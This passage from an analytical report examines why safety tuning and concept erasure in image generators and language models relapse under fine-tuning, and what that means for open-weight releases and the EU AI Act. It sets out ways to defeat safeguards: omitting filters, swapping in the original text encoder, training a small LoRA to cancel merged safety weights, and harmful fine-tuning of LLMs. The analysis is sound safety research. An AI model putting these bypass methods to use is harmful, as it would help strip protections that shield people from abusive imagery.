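ESD-x and UCE resist fine-tuning better than ESD-u, even though a learned embedding can recover more of the erased concept from them. If models relapsed mainly because the knowledge was blocked rather than removed, ESD-x and UCE should relapse first. Aladawi and colleagues attribute the difference to which layers fine-tuning changes. Ordinary fine-tuning updates the weights that ESD-u edited, so it can reverse the edit directly, whereas undoing ESD-x requires rebuilding a precise link between a phrase and a picture.

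The location of the edits can't be the whole explanation, however. Suriyakumar and colleagues appear to have used the cross-attention version of ESD in their main experiments, and the celebrities it erased came back almost completely. UCE edits the same layers, yet little of what it erased came back. Even when they fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers after UCE, so that all the later training was on the edited weights, resurgence was about as small as when they fine-tuned everything.

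The arithmetic of these layers suggests a reason. Cross-attention multiplies a text vector c by a matrix W. A training step on a caption with vector c′ changes W by some δc′ᵀ, so the output for the erased word changes by

δ(c′ · c)

If c′ and c are nearly perpendicular, this is close to zero, however large the step. UCE changes only the output for particular text vectors, so fine-tuning on captions about other things hardly affects its edit. ESD-x makes its edit through many small updates, which may spread over parts of the text vectors that most prompts share, where fine-tuning would easily alter them. This conjecture would explain why a calculated edit outlasts a trained one in the same layers. DUO lacks UCE's protection because it puts its suppression in layers that process every image.

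Some evidence from language models suggests that fine-tuning does not simply overwrite safety training. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned safety-trained chatbots on ordinary instructions and compared each model's loss on every test example before and after. The before and after losses correlated at between 0.77 and 0.995 on harmful content, depending on the model, but never above 0.51 on general instructions. For one model, Llama 3 8B, they also measured the curvature of the loss as the weights vary. Fine-tuning changed this curvature by 1.5 percent for harmful content and 20 percent for general content. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model rather than erasing it.

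The measurements don't quite show that, because loss on a harmful answer measures how improbable that text is under the model, and some texts are harder to predict than others. The same texts could stay harder to predict after fine-tuning even if the model became much more likely to answer harmful requests. The results do show that fine-tuning can weaken safety without changing everything the model does with harmful text, which is evidence against the cruder versions of the overwriting account.

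### Safety in the first few words

The best-known account of fragile safety in language models is *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). It compared how safety-trained models and versions without safety training predicted harmful answers, token by token (tokens are the word fragments that language models produce). The two sets of predictions differed mostly over the first few tokens and were much more alike after that. In effect, safety training had taught the models to open with a refusal.

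Experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training in language models mainly affects the first few words of an answer. When they made a Llama-2-7B model without safety training start its answers with a short apology and refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69 to 2 percent. When a safety-trained model had to continue an answer that already began harmfully, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50 percent as the harmful opening got longer. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six training steps, and the model's predictions changed most at the start of its answers. The researchers attribute this pattern to the training data, which almost never shows a refusal after a harmful beginning.

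Later work attributes the pattern partly to token-by-token training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the training signal from both supervised tuning and DPO shrinks at late positions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) notes that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive a training signal from many more parts of the loss.

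But the pattern is not inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured about three times as much total suppression of unsafe answers as with standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes ordinary safety training as shallow, but its own method spreads the change over a passage in which the model assesses the request before deciding whether to answer.

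### Could denoising steps play the part of words?

An image generator works through a sequence of denoising steps rather than tokens, with each step continuing from the last one's output. The early steps, when the image is mostly noise, settle the layout, and later steps fill in detail. Safety training could therefore be shallow in time, steering the early steps towards a safe layout while the later ones would still complete an unsafe picture.

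Lu and colleagues' unfinished-picture test is the closest counterpart to making a chatbot continue a harmful opening, and several erasure methods fail it in a similar way. The more steps the original model completes before the erased model takes over, the more often the erased concept appears. With ESD-x, the rate rose from 4 percent when the original model completed no steps to 38 percent after 5 steps and 55 percent after 10.

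There is reason to expect preference training to behave differently in image generators than in language models. In a language model, DPO adds up the evidence from all tokens of an answer and then computes one gradient weight, which shrinks once the model ranks the pair of answers correctly. If the opening tokens already separate the safe answer from the unsafe one, the weight shrinks for every later token as well. Diffusion-DPO starts from a similar total over all denoising steps, but its derivation then uses an inequality to replace the loss on that total with an average of separate losses, one per noise level. Training draws one noise level at a time and gives each its own gradient weight, so ranking a pair correctly at one level does not switch off training at the others.

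DUO's design also discourages changes concentrated at the start of generation. Its output-preserving term keeps the new model close to the old one at pure noise, where generation begins. The two images in a DUO pair share a coarse layout, so they look nearly the same under heavy noise and give the loss little difference to train on. Most of the change should therefore occur in the middle and late steps, the reverse of what Qi and colleagues found for tokens. The early steps may change more with AlignGuard, whose paired images match less closely.

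The theory of relapse doesn't clearly predict how relapse depends on the denoising step either. In the one-direction version of Suriyakumar and colleagues' model, suppose the new images have a variance of 0.01 along the erased direction. The initial pull on the erased weight is then ten times stronger in a very noisy step (α = 0.01) than in a nearly clean one (α = 0.99), but the weight eventually settles at about 1 in the noisy step and 5 in the clean one. A real denoiser shares its weights across all steps, so these effects mix.

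*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) includes a small case study in which steering at later denoising steps made images safer but also changed them more. Because the study tested an intervention during generation, it doesn't show which steps earlier safety training affected. No published study seems to have measured this step by step for a preference-trained image generator, though the literature is large and one could exist.

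The measurement would be easy to make. For each noise level t, a tester adds noise to a set of unsafe images and compares the noise estimates of the original and tuned models:

M(t) = wₜ · average of ‖ε̂′(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂_ref(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Here ε̂′ is the tuned model's estimate and wₜ is a known constant for each noise level. This is the direct equivalent of Qi and colleagues' comparison, because when both models add the same amount of randomness at a step, the standard measure of how much their predictions differ reduces to this squared distance. Computing M(t) on harmless images as well would show how much of the change is specific to unsafe content, and repeating the measurement after fine-tuning would show which steps revert first. If M(t) is concentrated at high noise, the suppression is shallow in time, limited mostly to the early steps, and training the later steps harder might deepen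 it, as staged training did for language models. If M(t) is spread evenly and the model still relapses, the cause is more likely to be which weights changed than which steps did.

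## What does this mean for models whose weights are public?

A hosted image generator returns only what the provider's servers let through. Someone who downloads the weights chooses the software that runs them, so a safeguard works only if it is built into the weights or that person keeps it.

### What a user can leave out

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What it takes to be without it |
|---|---|---|
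| Prompt and image filters | Separate programs | Running the model without them |
| Steering during generation (SLD, SAFREE) | Sampling code | Using an ordinary sampler |
| Safety LoRA in its own file | Optional file | Not loading it |
| Safety-tuned text encoder (SAGE) | Weights of a separate component | Having the original encoder |
| Safety LoRA merged into the denoiser | Denoiser weights | Retraining, or an input that gets past it |
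| Filtered training data | All the model's weights | Teaching the model the missing content |

Because SAGE changes only the text encoder, its protection disappears if the user pairs the denoiser with the original encoder, which is public.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* page, which distributes an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, shows that the text encoder, denoiser and safety filters can be run separately in practice. Its sample code has a remote server encode the prompt, then passes the resulting vectors to a denoiser on the user's own computer. Supplying vectors instead of words is thus an ordinary way to run this model. The sample code saves the image without filtering it. The licence requires filters or manual review, and the company provides filters with the model but relies on users to run them. It says it may contact known deployers at random to check.

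### What merging prevents

If a developer follows Liu and colleagues' advice and merges the AlignGuard adapter into the weights before release, users receive only W′, the sum of the original weights W and the adapter ΔW. Many pairs of W and ΔW add up to the same W′, so users can't simply subtract the adapter. Liu and colleagues say this makes the safety training hard to reverse "without re-training".

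Merging protects a model only if its original weights, W, were never public. Liu and colleagues tested AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, whose original weights anyone can download, so merging adds no protection against someone who wants the unsafe versions. Their advice to merge makes more sense for a new model that the developer tunes before its first release, which is the use they propose.

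The words "without re-training" exclude the main threat to open weights, which is retraining, and the paper doesn't measure that threat because it tests only text attacks. Someone who retrains the model doesn't need to recover ΔW exactly, because any change that restores the old behaviour is enough. One such change is −ΔW, which has rank 4 like ΔW itself, so a LoRA of the same size could cancel the safety training completely. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that LoRA would have 8,000 numbers, compared with a million in the full matrix. Nobody has measured how much training it would take to find something close to −ΔW for AlignGuard.

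Once a safeguard is merged into the weights, users can no longer simply omit it and must do some work to defeat it. Merging also leaves the architecture unchanged, so the safe model runs at the same speed and in the same software as the original. However, merging rules out Kim and colleagues' modular fine-tuning.

Park and colleagues also want developers to apply DUO before they release the weights, but for a different reason. They worry that attackers could manipulate the unlearning procedure to make a model more harmful. Tuning before release only ensures that people start from a safer model. It doesn't prevent the manipulation, because the procedure is public and works on any weights a person holds.

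Their advice to add dataset filtering or a safety checker is also harder to follow than it sounds. Elsewhere in the paper, they say open weights make such checkers easy to bypass and filtering is not feasible for very large datasets.

### What Black Forest Labs claims and what it has measured

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the safeguards in the FLUX.2 family, which includes FLUX.2 [dev] and four smaller models called [klein]. The company filtered the training data, then fine-tuned the models over several rounds to suppress child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent. The paper doesn't say whether this tuning used preference pairs, so the results are evidence about safety tuning in general.

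The company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test early, intermediate and final versions of its models. Cinder used nearly 4,000 prompts, some plain and some disguised, and tried to misuse the models' ability to edit uploaded photographs. Human labelers judged the output, which avoids some of the detector problems in the academic studies.

| Statement by Black Forest Labs | Published support |
|---|---|
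| FLUX.2 has over 10 times fewer vulnerabilities than other popular open-weight models | Cinder's tests, with rates shown relative to the worst model |
| Safety tuning cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent | Cinder's tests of earlier and final versions, without absolute rates |
| Standard moderation can nearly eliminate what remains | Later tests with Cinder, without a figure |
| The safeguards will be harder to get around than other models' | An expectation, with no measurement |

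These measurements are useful, but the missing absolute rates limit what readers can learn. "Ten times fewer" could mean 5 unsafe images per 100 prompts instead of 50, or 0.5 instead of 5. The comparison also mixes different tests, because Cinder tested both generation and editing in models that can do both, but only one of these in the others. Black Forest Labs paid for the work and published the summary itself.

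The listed attacks resemble the text-only test, with uploaded images added. None of them uses a learned embedding or searches for prompts with the model's gradients. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure robustness to fine-tuning or LoRAs. The company expects undoing the safeguards to take more expertise, data and computing power than with other models. That is plausible but worth measuring, because Kim and colleagues give examples of nudity returning in the earlier FLUX.1 [dev] after training on Pokémon images.

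The licences add less protection for some models than for others. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 [dev] and the larger [klein] models under a non-commercial licence. The two smallest [klein] models, with 4 billion parameters, are under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that doesn't require users to run filters. On its *flux.2-klein-4b* page, NVIDIA tells people who use one of these models through its software to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls themselves. Black Forest Labs expects the [klein] models to be the most widely used on personal computers, so the safety trained into their weights matters most. The [klein] models also had the fewest vulnerabilities in Cinder's tests.

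### Is safety worth adding if retraining can undo it?

The case against starts with the unprotected models that are already public, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, because nobody can withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Someone set on misuse can choose between an old model without safeguards and a new one with them. Let b_new and b_old be how much the person values the images from each, and c the effort of undoing the new model's safety. The person will use the new model only if

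b_new − c > b_old

If the new model is barely better than the old one, even a small c is enough to deter the person, but the safeguard prevents little harm because they can get nearly the same images from the old model. The safeguard matters more when the new model is much better, for example at producing realistic likenesses, but then the person will also put more effort into defeating it.

One person can also retrain the model and post the result as a LoRA adapter, and then everyone else only has to download it. How hard the model is to misuse therefore depends partly on how well the sites that host adapters moderate them. Black Forest Labs says that it requests takedowns and that moderation at Hugging Face and Civitai is improving, but it gives no figures for either.

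The main reason for safety training is to protect people who aren't trying to get unsafe images. An untreated model can show exposed body parts even when the prompt is harmless. Safety in the weights protects users who don't know about filters and those using apps whose developers didn't add one. On Stable Diffusion XL, AlignGuard cut the rate of inappropriate images from 31 to 8 percent on I2P and from 47 to 11 percent on Unsafe Diffusion, both collections of prompts written by people.

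It also requires little compute from the developer. For Stable Diffusion, each of AlignGuard's seven adapters took about two hours to train on one graphics card, or 14 hours in all. For the larger Stable Diffusion XL, the total was about 126 hours, which is small compared with training the model itself.

These benefits last only if the safety survives what ordinary users do, including harmless fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of such fine-tuning on a preference-trained image generator. Newer models may reduce the need for fine-tuning. FLUX.2 [dev], for example, can copy a character or style from a reference image without extra training, so some people no longer need to train an adapter. Even so, the model's page lists 65 adapters and 26 fine-tuned versions.

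Both arguments can be right, because they concern different people. Safety training probably does little to stop someone with the skill and motivation to retrain a model, at least while comparable models without safeguards are available. It has more effect on everyone else, including people who would misuse a model only if it were easy.

### Filtering the training data instead

If data filtering kept a model from learning something, later training would have to teach it from scratch rather than just undo a small correction, as it could with safety tuning.

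The evidence on how much harder it is to teach a concept to a model that never saw it than to one that unlearned it comes from small models and is mixed. In *UNO*'s experiments, models that had never seen a class learned it less well than unlearned models relearned it when the classes were faces, but better when they were digits. The digit control for Concept Inversion, however, favours filtering the training data.

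None of these experiments used a large text-to-image model or harmful content. A large model trained without a particular kind of image still learns a lot about lighting, poses and anatomy, which could help it learn the missing content quickly. Filtering the training data probably slows that later learning, but the experiments don't show by how much, and the slowdown could be small.

Filtering is also incomplete, and Liu and colleagues consider full control over web-scale training data nearly impossible. Black Forest Labs nevertheless filtered out several categories of nude and pornographic images, and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit, to remove known child sexual abuse material. The company also filtered out lawful material because a model can combine lawful elements into an unlawful picture.

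Black Forest Labs' own figures suggest that filtering the training data was not enough. Its safety tuning removed 77 to 98 percent of the vulnerabilities that testers had found in earlier versions of the same models, which had all been trained on filtered data. Tuning is also much easier to revise. The company tuned FLUX.2 [dev] further after outside testers reported weaknesses, whereas correcting a mistake in the filter could mean training the model again. The two methods complement each other, and a developer could add defenses that simulate retraining to either one.

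### What EU law asks of providers

Since 2 December 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, has banned certain AI systems in the European Union that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new provisions. The ban on intimate images covers realistic material showing an identifiable person, so it doesn't apply to nudity or violence in general.

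Being able to generate such material does not by itself put a system under the ban. A provider breaks the rule if the system is intended for that purpose. It also breaks the rule if both of the following are true:

1. The output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that a user can get without "significant technical modification".
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the output, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and that correct misuse when someone observes or reports it.

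The recitals, which explain the law's purpose but aren't binding on their own, give examples of adequate measures. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm William Fry, lists cleaned training data, refusal training, output filtering, usage restrictions and abuse detection among them. The firm thinks a provider that relied on contract terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. On that reading, a licence that forbids misuse would not be enough for an open-weight model with no other protection.

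The law sets no maximum failure rate, and most of the academic results would be poor evidence of compliance. They measure nudity in images generated from text, mostly of invented people. The banned images show identifiable people, and users can make them by editing an uploaded photograph. The tests of DUO and AlignGuard don't cover such editing. Cinder's tests of FLUX.2 come much closer to measuring what the law bans, because the labelers considered whether the person was identifiable.

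How the modification clause applies to open weights is uncertain. An adversarial prompt doesn't change the system, so a provider could not use the clause to excuse a failure caused by one. Deliberate retraining looks more like a significant modification. Skipping a filter or loading a shared LoRA takes very little skill, and it isn't clear from the quoted text whether either counts. If neither does, a provider that releases an otherwise unprotected model with a removable filter is in a weak legal position, and safety merged into the weights becomes more valuable legally as well as technically. The ban also may not cover a model released on its own, because it concerns AI systems and the AI Act treats a model as a component of a system.

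In April, before the law was final, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers, particularly of open-source systems, should not be liable for jailbreaks or misuse by others if they had taken appropriate precautions. The adopted text protects providers with adequate safeguards, but those safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, so a known jailbreak could still count against a provider.

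Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized companies). Enforcement has started slowly. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, a summary of a Politico report, nine of the ten most popular websites in the EU for digitally undressing people were still accessible on the ban's first day, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators.

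The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027 (*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The final version could help developers of open-weight models most by clarifying whether leaving out a filter or adding a small adapter counts as a significant technical modification.
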